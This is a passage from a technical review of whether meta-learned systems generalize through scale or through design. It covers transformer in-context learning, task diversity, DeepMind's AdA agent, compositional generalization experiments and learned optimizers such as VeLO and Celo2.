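These datasets are best seen as new parts of one family of tasks. Once a random matrix has scrambled the pixels, digits and clothes both become vectors of the same length, to be sorted into the same number of classes. A method that labels each vector by its resemblance to earlier ones would work on either. The transformer couldn't accept a problem with larger inputs or more classes, which Kirsch and colleagues list as a limitation. So the result supports a general method for one form of classification, which is much narrower than "general-purpose" suggests.

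The low scores on CIFAR10 and SVHN are weaker evidence against generality than they seem, because gradient descent did even worse with the same 99 examples. Photographs of animals are hard to tell apart by raw pixels. Kirsch and colleagues also tried passing the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scrambling that network's outputs instead of the pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%, although they had meta-trained the transformer only on MNIST. The learning method carried over to the photographs, but it needed a separate source of knowledge about what photographs contain.

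### Memory and the long plateau

The LSTM in the table reached only 25% on MNIST, so it struggled even with new tasks from its own training distribution. Kirsch and colleagues suspected that it had too little memory at test time. They call this memory the state, meaning everything that a network can carry forward from earlier examples to the next prediction. In an LSTM, it is a hidden vector of fixed length. A transformer can look back at what it computed for every earlier example in every layer, so its state grows in proportion to

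$$N_K \times N_L \times N_T,$$

where $N_K$ is the size of the vectors it stores, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the length of the sequence. For illustration, vectors of 64 numbers, four layers and 100 examples give a product of 25,600. An LSTM with a hidden vector of 256 numbers has about a hundredth of that to work with, even though it may have half a million weights.

Among several architectures trained with different state (memory) sizes, those with equally large states learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. In this experiment, then, memory size predicted success better than parameter count, the usual measure of model size.

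This result fits both readings. Developers can add memory, so it counts as a kind of scale, but the architecture determines how many weights that memory requires. The number of weights in an LSTM grows with the square of the size of its hidden vector, so one with 25,600 hidden numbers would need several billion weights. A limit that scale could remove in principle may therefore be structural at any budget developers can afford.

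With many tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the loss on unseen tasks rose because the transformer was picking up small accidental biases in its training data. Adding tasks lengthened the plateau, and larger batches shortened it. Kirsch and colleagues stopped the runs in this comparison at 50,000 steps. By then, the transformers had generalized only if the batches were large enough and there were enough tasks but not too many. With more tasks, they were still on the plateau, though Kirsch and colleagues think that longer training might have moved some of these runs past it. An experiment that adds tasks without adding training therefore can't show whether too many tasks impose a structural limit or only delay generalization.

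The plateau disappeared when they made the training tasks less varied. For part of each batch, they used one fixed assignment of labels instead of drawing a random one. The transformer memorised that assignment and then generalized, even when the bias was heavy. Changing a numerical setting in Adam, the rule that updated the weights, more than halved the plateau. So the figure of 8,192 isn't a constant, because the number of tasks needed for generalization depends partly on the details of training.

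### How wide a gap can a transformer cross?

In the image experiments, each additional random matrix increased both the number and variety of training tasks, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers can separate them using linear regression, where they can also calculate the best possible predictor.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training tasks. Below it, more training data moved transformers towards the Bayesian mixture over those tasks, while above it more data moved them towards ridge regression, the best predictor for new tasks from the same underlying distribution. Transformers with more layers or wider ones needed more training tasks before they generalized.

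Goddard and colleagues tested transformers on new regions of the task family. Transformers trained on tasks from one cap of a sphere generalized to the whole sphere once the cap's half-angle $\phi$ passed about 120°. Each sequence contained 50 examples, and they measured the error separately in 5° bands, out to 175° from the centre of the cap. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

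The switch seems to depend more on angle than on how much of the sphere's surface the training tasks cover. It stayed near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, though a cap of that size covers only 75% of the surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the surface lies close to the equator. In ten dimensions, a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Even with this coverage, the farthest test tasks were 55° from the nearest task that a model with a 120° cap could have trained on.

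The best possible predictor for the training distribution can't generalize across that gap, because it gives no weight to vectors outside the cap. At best, it can predict using the training vector closest to the true one. If the two are 55° apart, its mean squared error is $2 - 2\cos 55° \approx 0.85$, hardly better than the 1.0 it would get by always predicting zero. In their phase diagram, Goddard and colleagues counted a model as generalizing only if its error was below 0.04, so the transformers that passed behaved very differently from this predictor.

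On tasks inside their training cap, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares when they had seen only a few examples, because they had learned which answers were likely. Models trained on wide caps lacked this advantage and performed about as well as least squares, but their error did not fall to zero after ten noise-free examples, as the error of least squares does.

This complicates the scale reading, on which larger models and longer training should help. Both should bring a network closer to the best predictor for its training distribution, but here that predictor is the one that can't generalize. Goddard and colleagues varied the depth from two layers to ten and found that the switch stayed at the same angle. Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold for larger models. Together, these results suggest that size alone does little to help a network generalize to new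 regression tasks. Both experiments used small networks, however, and size could have a different effect where the method is harder to represent than linear regression.

In the phase diagram of the 480 models, the boundary between success and failure outside the cap was diagonal, so the cap angle a model needed to succeed there depended on how many tasks it was trained on. Models trained on few tasks from a wide cap did badly even on new tasks from that cap, perhaps because the training tasks were spread too thinly.

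The switch also appeared in some problems beyond linear regression. It came at about 135° when the answers were yes or no. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks with 12 parameters, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues chose the parameters, so there is evidently no universal angle. All of these tests still used tasks from the training family, though from new regions of it.

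Goddard and colleagues also review other researchers' tests of harder shifts. Transformers failed when the inputs $x$ came from a new distribution, though Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs were too uniform. They also failed when the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, they largely failed even after training on diverse tasks from the old families. Of the three shifts, this last one is the closest to a new family.

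### When variety helps more than number

Two more recent theoretical accounts explain why some additional tasks help and others don't. Both analyze a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which is simple enough to solve exactly, and then check the results on ordinary transformers.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied regression tasks whose vectors lie in one of two subspaces. A subspace is a flat slice through the space of all task vectors, like a plane through the origin in three dimensions. In their experiments, the full space had 20 dimensions and each subspace had five. Every training vector came from one subspace or the other, but the test tasks mixed the two, at an angle $\theta$ between them.

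They proved that, with long enough inputs, the simplified transformer's error falls to the noise in the answers, $\sigma^2$, at every such angle. It succeeds on tasks that had essentially no chance of appearing in training. A test slice tilted by $\theta$ out of the space that the training slices span gives a different result:

$$\text{error} = q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of dimensions that the training slices span together. With $q = 10$ and no noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 2.5, and a tilt of 90° gives an error of 10, which is what the model would get by always answering zero. Longer inputs don't help. A model with the architecture of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, showed the same pattern in both tests.

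This formula does not include the number of tasks. As with the missing coin, more tasks of the same kind would change nothing, while tasks in one new direction would extend the region where the model succeeds. Least squares, which assumes nothing about the directions, would solve all of these test tasks. The transformer fails because it learned in training to ignore some directions. This looks more like a limitation of the training distribution, though Kwon and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of in-context learning.

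Spanning the space is not sufficient, though, at least for ordinary transformers with finite inputs. The vectors in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, but the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on such caps failed on tasks outside them. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to caps, because it assumes task vectors centred on zero. A transformer seems to need substantial variation in every direction.

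Kwon and colleagues also found that variety can shorten the plateau. If two slices share some directions, those directions appear in every training task and produce a signal twice as strong as the others. The model learns them first, then quickly learns the rest. If the slices share none, training takes as long as it would without the mixture. This fits the image experiments, where additional tasks lengthened the plateau but giving many sequences the same labels removed it. Training on different tasks seems to speed up learning when the tasks have something in common.

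Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, went a step further and asked how strongly the training tasks vary in each direction. They described the training and test tasks by covariance matrices, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, and derived a formula for the error that includes a term for misalignment. A crude version of that term is

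$$\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(C_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. It is large when the test tasks vary mainly in directions where the training tasks hardly vary. Suppose that there are two directions, with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If all the test variance of 2 lies in the first direction, the term is about 0.56. If it all lies in the second, the term is 5, nine times as large. Their full measure also allows for the limited number of tasks and examples.

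Adding distinct training tasks steadily reduced the error on well-aligned test tasks, but on badly aligned ones the error could fall and then rise, or rise from the start. The error probably rises because a model trained on more tasks learns the training distribution more accurately, including how little the weak directions matter there. It then gives less weight to evidence about those directions and does worse on tests that depend on them.

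Across different test distributions, the full measure also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, compared with 0.96 for the crude version. This is good evidence for the intermediate view that the mix of tasks matters more than their number, though again only for new regions of linear regression.

Letey and colleagues found that when distinct training tasks were scarce, concentrating training on the strongest directions gave a lower predicted error than training on tasks from the test distribution. The model learned a few directions well instead of many badly. This advantage faded as the number of tasks grew. Developers can only choose training tasks this way if they know roughly what the test tasks will be, and a general-purpose system is supposed to cope with tasks that nobody has specified.

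### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The largest experiment of this kind used agents that learn from reward. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. When the simulator hides the rules, the agent has to discover them by experiment.

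AdA gets several trials of each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent's memory does not, so what it learned in one trial can help in the next. On a task where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations in the early trials, found one that worked, and then carried it out more efficiently.

Bauer and colleagues tested the agent, AdA, on 1,000 new tasks from the generator that had produced its training tasks, after removing any overlap. AdA improved with further trials in more than 80% of cases. The researchers also tested it on 30 handwritten tasks, which cover at most new regions of the task space, since they use the same kinds of object, rule and control. On these, AdA improved at about the same rate as human players, although the players had reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

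They then varied three things:

- **Model size.** They increased the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of about 44. Scores rose, especially on the harder tasks and when the agent had more trials to learn from.
- **Memory length.** They extended the memory from an effective 600 time steps to 4,200. Scores kept rising beyond 1,800 steps, even when a whole run of five trials took at most 1,500.
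- **Task pool.** They compared 200 million tasks (4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games) with 25 billion (50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games). The larger pool gave higher scores, and the difference was greater for the larger of two models.

Bauer and colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the remaining gap, $-\log(1 - \text{score})$, against the logarithm of model size or memory, and the results lay roughly on a straight line. On such a plot, a straight line means that each doubling removes a constant fraction of the gap, as the scale reading predicts. But a score of 1 only means matching a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks, and the line describes tasks from the training generator, so it doesn't show how the error would change on a new family of tasks.

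The most useful of these findings is how model size interacts with the size of the task pool. Bauer and colleagues concluded that large models are especially prone to overfitting when the pool is small, and that even 200 million tasks can count as small. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work leading up to AdA, likewise stresses that model size, memory and tasks help most when they grow together. Simple environments also limited how much a larger model could gain.

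These results also depended on the architecture, the choice of tasks and the training method. A recurrent network without attention didn't adapt at all. Drawing tasks evenly from the pool worked much worse than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything. When Bauer and colleagues trained a 265-million-parameter model from scratch, it did worse than one with 23 million parameters. The larger model did better only when it spent its first 4 billion frames of training imitating a trained 23-million-parameter agent.

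Memory also helped only if training required agents to use it. Agents trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and a correspondingly longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour, but extending the memory alone did not help.

Some of AdA's failures closely matched gaps in its training distribution. Human players could solve a handwritten task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, and Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, showing AdA a human demonstration sometimes worked remarkably well, but it didn't overcome the limits of the training tasks. AdA had billions of tasks available, so this is a small piece of evidence that the number of tasks is a poor guide to the kinds of situation they cover.

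### Agents on families that training left out

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines task scaling as adding goals within an environment whose rules stay the same, and argues that this strengthens generalization within that environment. XLand, where AdA was trained, goes further because its object rules change from task to task. But its physics, controls and language for describing goals stay fixed, so its 25 billion tasks vary much less than 25 billion separate environments would.

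More recent agents have been tested on task families that were missing from meta-training. The agent in *METTA* (2026) uses a long-term memory to work out what a task requires from a few attempts. On held-out families in Meta-World, the benchmark of robot-arm tasks, its success rate exceeded those of competing methods by up to about 40%. The AdA experiments included no such test of new families. The improvement in *METTA* came with a change in the memory design.

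However, beating other methods doesn't show how close the agent is to solving the held-out tasks. The same robot arm performs all the tasks, and in a plot of the agent's internal representations, the held-out tasks appeared near related training tasks. The agent may have generalized by matching each new task to the most similar training task, in which case it would do less well on a family of tasks unlike any in training.

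The training and test games differ more in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). Its method, ORBIT, trains a language model across repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and rewards it for its total score over the attempts. The test games include Mastermind and mazes, which have different rules, observations and winning strategies, so a fixed trick from the training games would be of little use. This is the right kind of test for a general method, but using a language model makes the results harder to interpret, because the model may have known the test games before meta-training. Its pretraining text almost certainly contained descriptions of Mastermind and of how to solve a maze.

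## Can models solve new combinations of parts they have learned?

No training set can contain every task, so the scale reading is plausible only if training on some tasks prepares a model for the rest. It might, because tasks share parts. A cook who can chop, fry and simmer can follow a recipe that nobody has cooked before. Compositional generalization is the corresponding ability in a model to solve new combinations of parts that it has seen only in other combinations.

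### How few tasks could be enough

Suppose every task has $T$ steps and each step uses one of $D$ parts, so there are $D^T$ possible tasks. With ten parts, five steps give 100,000 tasks and six steps give a million. A model that learned the parts would have much less to learn. Even if it had to learn each part separately for each step, five-step tasks would involve only $10 \times 5 = 50$ things to learn, and ten well-chosen tasks could show it all of them.

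Tasks drawn at random repeat themselves, so more are needed. The chance that $n$ random tasks all miss a given part at a given step is $(1 - 1/D)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n/D}$. With $DT$ pairs of part and step, the chance of missing any of them is at most $DT\,e^{-n/D}$, and this falls to 1% when

$$n = D \ln(100\,DT).$$

With ten parts and five steps, there are 100,000 possible tasks, and $n$ is about 85, less than a thousandth of that total. Increasing the number of steps to ten raises the number of tasks to ten billion but raises $n$ only to about 92.

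*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained on this many tasks can identify a new task from the family with at most a 2% chance of error. The proof assumes that each step has a finite set of possible parts, that the examples show the output of every step, and that different parts give measurably different outputs. The training tasks must be sampled uniformly at random, with unlimited examples of each, but a modest number of examples is enough for the new task. The learner in the proof is a procedure designed for the purpose, so the result doesn't establish that a transformer would learn to do the same.

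Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this by training transformers on parity problems. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model gets example strings with their answers, then has to predict the answer for a new string. In one version, it also learns to write the answer so far after counting each bit at a secret position. If those bits are 1, 0 and 1, it writes 1, 1, 0.

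With seven secret positions in a 15-bit string, there are 6,435 possible tasks, but transformers that learned to write running answers needed only 122 training tasks to exceed 95% accuracy on unseen ones. With three secret positions there are only 455 tasks, yet accuracy rose with the number of training tasks in much the same way. In an experiment on chains of additions and multiplications, a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of more than 33 million. Results were less favourable for chains of translations between languages, where the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, perhaps because errors accumulated.

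Without the running answers, this generalization disappeared. On a smaller family of 45 parity tasks, accuracy on new tasks stayed only slightly above chance, however many tasks the transformer trained on. The counting argument explains this, because when training includes only final answers, each set of secret positions is a separate part and every task has one step, so tasks share no parts. Running answers also make the secret easier to find. A solver can test 15 candidates for each position in turn, which takes about 105 checks for seven positions, instead of testing up to 6,435 possible sets.

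The choice of training tasks mattered too. The transformer could combine parts it had never seen together, but it couldn't use a familiar part at an unfamiliar step. In a test with three secret positions out of ten, listed in order, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every task that contained both positions 4 and 6 from training, and accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%. When they instead removed every task in which position 5 came second, accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though the remaining 100 of the 120 tasks included some with position 5 in first or third place.

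### Scaling the network as well as the tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, also varied the size of the model. They used $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights. To make a task, they chose up to $K$ modules, multiplied each by a number between 0.5 and 1, and added the results to get the weights of a small network. The model had to predict the small network's output from an input and a description of the task. Because order doesn't matter in a sum, there are fewer than $M^K$ combinations of modules, but there are still about 906,000 ways to choose six modules out of 32.

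Redhardt and colleagues held out between an eighth and 99.9% of the distinct tasks for testing. They used 8 to 32 modules and ordinary feed-forward networks with about 100,000 to tens of millions of parameters. Given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on the held-out tasks, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for a near-perfect score grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Results were similar for agents in a grid world whose rewards combined several parts.

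They also proved that a network can approximate any such family to within an error $\varepsilon$ with a number of neurons of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M.$$

A network that memorised every task would need a number of neurons that grows exponentially with $K$, so the earlier description-length argument applies here with neurons in place of bits. The experiments suggest that training can find the compact solution or something close to it.

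The result requires that every module appear somewhere in training and that no group of modules appear only with one another. The paper's first version was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, but the later title's "can lead" describes the result better.

### A null result on grid puzzles

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on puzzles and found no benefit from size. Its program draws coloured objects on a grid and applies a sequence of transformations, such as moving, rotating or cropping them. A code in the input lists the transformations in order, so the model only has to carry them out. In one experiment, models trained on moving up, rotating, mirroring and some pairs of these. They were then tested on moving combined with rotating, a pair left out of training.

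In experiments of this kind, the best of four architectures solved 81% of new puzzles that used trained sequences but 0.1% of those that used the held-out pair. Models trained on one or two transformations solved 4% to 8% of puzzles that required three in a row. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues then trained two kinds of looped transformer, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters. Larger models were not significantly better at unseen combinations. Training another transformer on ten times as many examples didn't help either.

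A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, but this strict scoring doesn't explain the failure, because in a run with a million examples the model got only about 30% of the object cells right on the held-out pair. In 73% of cases, its output exactly matched what one of the trained sequences would have produced, though this share was much lower in runs with fewer examples.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture being structurally unable to succeed. Their experiments don't establish that, because they increased the size of the models and the number of examples but barely changed the variety of tasks. The generator has 28 transformations, but each of these experiments used only three, which gives at most eleven training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found that increasing size helped only when there were enough tasks.

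### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of the amount and variety of data separately. They trained image classifiers to recognise two properties, such as colour and shape, each with $n$ possible values. Each value appeared in only $k$ combinations in the training images. With three values per property and one combination per value, the classifiers saw three of the nine possible combinations. When the number of images was quadrupled, accuracy on the six unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower than on the three seen in training.

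Adding values or combinations did help, even when the total number of images was fixed. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when training covered less than 10% of the grid, and exceeded 90% on most datasets when it covered more than about 75%. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same pattern for image generators. At a fixed dataset size, more combinations raised accuracy, but more images of each combination did not.

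Uselis and colleagues also found that classifiers that generalized well represented the two properties by something close to addition. If $u$ is the network's internal vector for an image, then

$$u_{\text{blue circle}} \approx u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}}.$$

If the vector for each combination is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue square are enough to work out the vector for a blue circle. If there are also enough independent directions, two combinations per value are provably enough to work out the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The same arithmetic suggests why the known combinations have to be connected through shared colours and shapes. If red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles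 and stars, adding and subtracting the known vectors cannot give the vector for a green square.

In practice, networks became strongly additive only after training on most of the combinations, which left few new ones to generalize to. The large pretrained vision models CLIP and DINOv2 were partly additive, with accuracy above 90% on some properties and much lower on others. The theorem shows how little data an ideal representation would need, but not how to learn such a representation from little data.

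Choosing training tasks carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), a robot's instructions had three slots with four options each, making 64 tasks. Training on 16 tasks, chosen to include every pair of options from different slots exactly once, gave 78.2% success on the unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64.

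### Why the results disagree

Model size probably isn't the main reason. The 25-million-parameter models in COGITAO were within the range where Redhardt and colleagues saw improvement, although sizes aren't strictly comparable across such different tasks.

Coverage explains more, but meeting the usual conditions isn't sufficient. The move-and-rotate experiment met them, since every transformation appeared in training and mirroring connected the other two. The number of parts may matter more. When Uselis and colleagues used three values per property and trained on six of the nine combinations, accuracy at recognising digits still fell by about 78% on the other three. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot trained on a third of the possible verb-adjective-noun commands. Its success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to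 29% when a smaller vocabulary reduced the number of possible commands from 180 to 48. The description-length argument would explain this, since a few combinations take little space to store.

Results also depend on task design, especially whether the model trains on intermediate steps. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of functions applied to strings. When the functions were random lookup tables, models trained only on final outputs scored zero on unseen sequences, even with just two steps. Models that also trained on the intermediate outputs were nearly perfect.

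The models trained on final outputs seemed to do much better with familiar functions such as sorting, because some unseen sequences were equivalent to trained ones. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same answer as taking the letter first and then sorting. Accuracy was 70% when training and test shared these equivalents, but fell to 4% when they didn't. Larger transformers followed similar trends. A test can therefore contain unseen sequences that don't require a model to compute anything new.

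COGITAO's models also trained only on final outputs, so Pruthi and colleagues' results suggest they should score near zero. But in an easier version of COGITAO that used only movements, a transformer solved 30–51% of the held-out pairs. None of its outputs matched a trained sequence, so equivalent sequences don't explain the score. The module experiments are another exception, since their networks also trained only on final outputs. Movements and modules both combine by addition, whereas the result of rotating and cropping depends on the order. Perhaps models can learn additive combinations from final outputs but usually need intermediate steps for order-dependent ones, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

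For parity, training on more tasks barely helped until researchers changed the training method, as the structural reading predicts. After the change, accuracy on new tasks rose with the number of training tasks, as the scale reading predicts. However, the new method required researchers to supply the answer to every step, which they could do only because they already knew how to divide up the problem. Changing the architecture is another option. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found, across more than 5,000 trained vision models, that networks designed to keep attributes separate generalized much better with few extra parameters.

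Large language models, which can write their own intermediate steps, did better on COGITAO than the small models, though not well. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave several of them five worked examples per puzzle. When the researchers also named the transformations, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 puzzles whose combination appeared in the examples and 14 of 50 whose combination did not. Newer models have since replaced it, and both scores are hard to interpret because its training data are unknown. Training on combinations can also help large language models. *CompoWorld* (2026) compared training on 1,000 recorded attempts from single environments with training on the same number from combined ones. On one test of office automation, training on the combined environments raised the score from 12.8 to 33.3.

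### When a part is new

In all the successful tests, the model had already seen every part. Suppose the family of ten parts needs an eleventh. There are now 161,051 five-step tasks, and 38% of them use the new part. With 20 steps, the share is 85%. A model that handled every combination of the original ten still couldn't carry out the missing step. The theorem for sequences covers only parts that the learner identified in training, and Redhardt and colleagues expect a network to fail on a module it never saw. A proper test would demonstrate the new part and then require the model to combine it with old ones, which none of these experiments does.

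A defender of scale can reply that new parts are usually combinations of smaller ones, so perhaps a model needs only a small basic set, just as a programming language with seven instructions can express any computation. But a task built from such small parts takes many more steps, and each step is a chance to fail. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes a five-step task 99.5% of the time and a 5,000-step task less than 1% of the time.

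Finding the right sequence is harder still. In these experiments, the model either received the list of parts or could identify them from examples. A model given only a goal must choose among $D^T$ sequences, or $10^{50}$ for ten parts and 50 steps. To make that search feasible, it would need the short names for recurring pieces described earlier.

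## Did learned optimizers and update rules become general through scale or through design?

For a learned optimizer, each task is an entire training run, which is a search for good weights in a space that may have billions of dimensions. An optimizer that was meta-trained on tiny networks and then worked on any large one would have learned something very general. Some learned optimizers now come close to this after a few hours of meta-training on one GPU. Design seems to have contributed more to this than scale, but people built in much of the generality instead of having the optimizers learn it.

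### What a learned optimizer receives and produces

At every step of training, an optimizer decides how to change each weight in a network. Its main information is the gradient $g_t$, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of $g_t$. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight,

$$m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta' v_t + (1-\beta')\, g_t^2,$$

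and moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. The average $m$, called momentum, smooths out noise between batches of data, and $\sqrt{v}$ adjusts for how large the gradients usually are.

Most of the learned optimizers in this section keep such averages but replace the formula $m/\sqrt{v}$ with a small network. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the design that Metz and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each weight, the network receives the weight's current value, its gradient, three versions of $m$ with short, medium and long memories, the average $v$, and averages of the squared gradients across the weight's row and column. It also receives the number of steps completed. From 39 such numbers it produces two, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $a$, and the weight changes by

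$$\Delta\theta = -\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 a},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. The network has fewer than 200 parameters. Because it handles every weight separately, it can train networks of any size.

In the inner loop of meta-training, the learned optimizer, with parameters $\omega$, trains one task's network for $T$ steps. The outer loop adjusts $\omega$ to reduce the average loss over the run:

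$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\right].$$

Working backwards through thousands of training steps to calculate how $\omega$ affected the loss gives very noisy estimates, so researchers often use evolution strategies instead. These methods add random noise to $\omega$ to make several slightly different optimizers, run each one, and move $\omega$ towards those with lower losses. A variant called persistent evolution strategies adjusts $\omega$ about every 50 steps without restarting the run, which saves a great deal of computation.

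### The generality that comes with the gradient

If an optimizer changes the weights by $-\eta u$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then for small steps

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \eta u) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot u.$$

The loss falls whenever $g \cdot u$ is positive, meaning the update points less than 90° away from the direction of steepest descent. This condition doesn't depend on the task, so an optimizer that has learned only to keep its updates roughly in line with the gradient will make progress on image classification, translation or anything else with a smooth loss, as long as someone chooses a suitable step size.

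Part of a learned optimizer's generality comes from gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the gradient $g$ from each new task's loss, so the optimizer doesn't need to have been trained on similar tasks. An in-context learner, by contrast, gets only examples and has to learn how an error should change its next prediction. A learned optimizer can also be retargeted, as Wentworth requires of general-purpose search, because it accepts the gradient of any loss. But gradient descent can already be retargeted without any meta-training.

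The optimizer in Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, is an especially clear case, because it can only mix past gradients. It stores averages $S_1, \dots, S_H$ of the gradients from successive stretches of training, and updates each group of weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_{h} \alpha_h S_h.$$

A network of 37,389 parameters sets the coefficients $\alpha_h$. Choi and colleagues meta-trained it for 0.87 GPU-hours on 160-step training runs of four classification networks, each with fewer than 10,000 parameters. The learned optimizer then trained a small language model for 100,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. It also did better than Adam on image classification and on nine tests with graph data, where its average accuracy was 76.5% and Adam's was 73.8%.

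The learned optimizer was meta-trained on only four tasks, so varied meta-training can't explain these results. The comparisons also somewhat favor the learned optimizer, since Choi and colleagues ran Adam and the other baselines at their default settings. In the main language-model tests, Adam still trained the input and output layers. In the image test, ordinary gradient descent with momentum reached 32.5% accuracy at the point of lowest validation loss, compared with 31.1% for the learned optimizer.

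However, receiving the gradient isn't enough to make a learned optimizer general. Most earlier learned optimizers received it too, and many still failed outside their training distribution. Small errors can accumulate over a long run, and a step that is safe in one network may wreck another.

### VeLO and Celo2

VeLO, released by Metz and colleagues in 2022, is the main attempt to solve these problems through scale. Its meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning) and covered thousands of varied tasks, including some with vision transformers and the ImageNet photographs. VeLO combines several small networks like the one described above, controlled by a larger recurrent network that tracks the loss and the progress of training. The user specifies how long training will last, and VeLO sets the step sizes. It outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks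 but, according to Moudgil and colleagues, failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters.

Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four tasks, in which a small network classified images from MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR10 or SVHN, all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months come to about 2.9 million TPU-hours, several hundred thousand times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ. Yet Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training, and was competitive with a well-tuned AdamW (a widely used version of Adam).

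Moudgil and colleagues changed what the small network is responsible for. It no longer predicts a magnitude. Instead, Celo2 divides the update $u$ for each weight matrix by its typical size,

$$u \leftarrow \frac{u}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights in the matrix. If an unfamiliar model makes the raw output ten times too large, the division removes the error. The learned network now controls only the direction of the update.

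Before this division, Celo2 orthogonalizes the update. Any matrix can be written as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. A few directions usually dominate an update. Orthogonalization replaces the matrix with something close to $UV^\top$, so that directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both end up at about 1, and rarely used directions also get trained. Researchers had already developed this step by hand for the Muon optimizer. AdamW still updates some of the weights, including biases and, in language models, the table that turns words into vectors.

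Finally, the user chooses the step size $\eta$. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for each task and reported the best. They also specified a schedule in which the step size rises briefly at the start and then gradually declines.

On ImageNet, Celo2 trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in its meta-training. It did better than tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO, unlike Celo2, had seen ImageNet during meta-training. Celo2 also trained agents on three Atari games with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy, and the data change as the agent improves. Celo2 roughly matched tuned AdamW on these games, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

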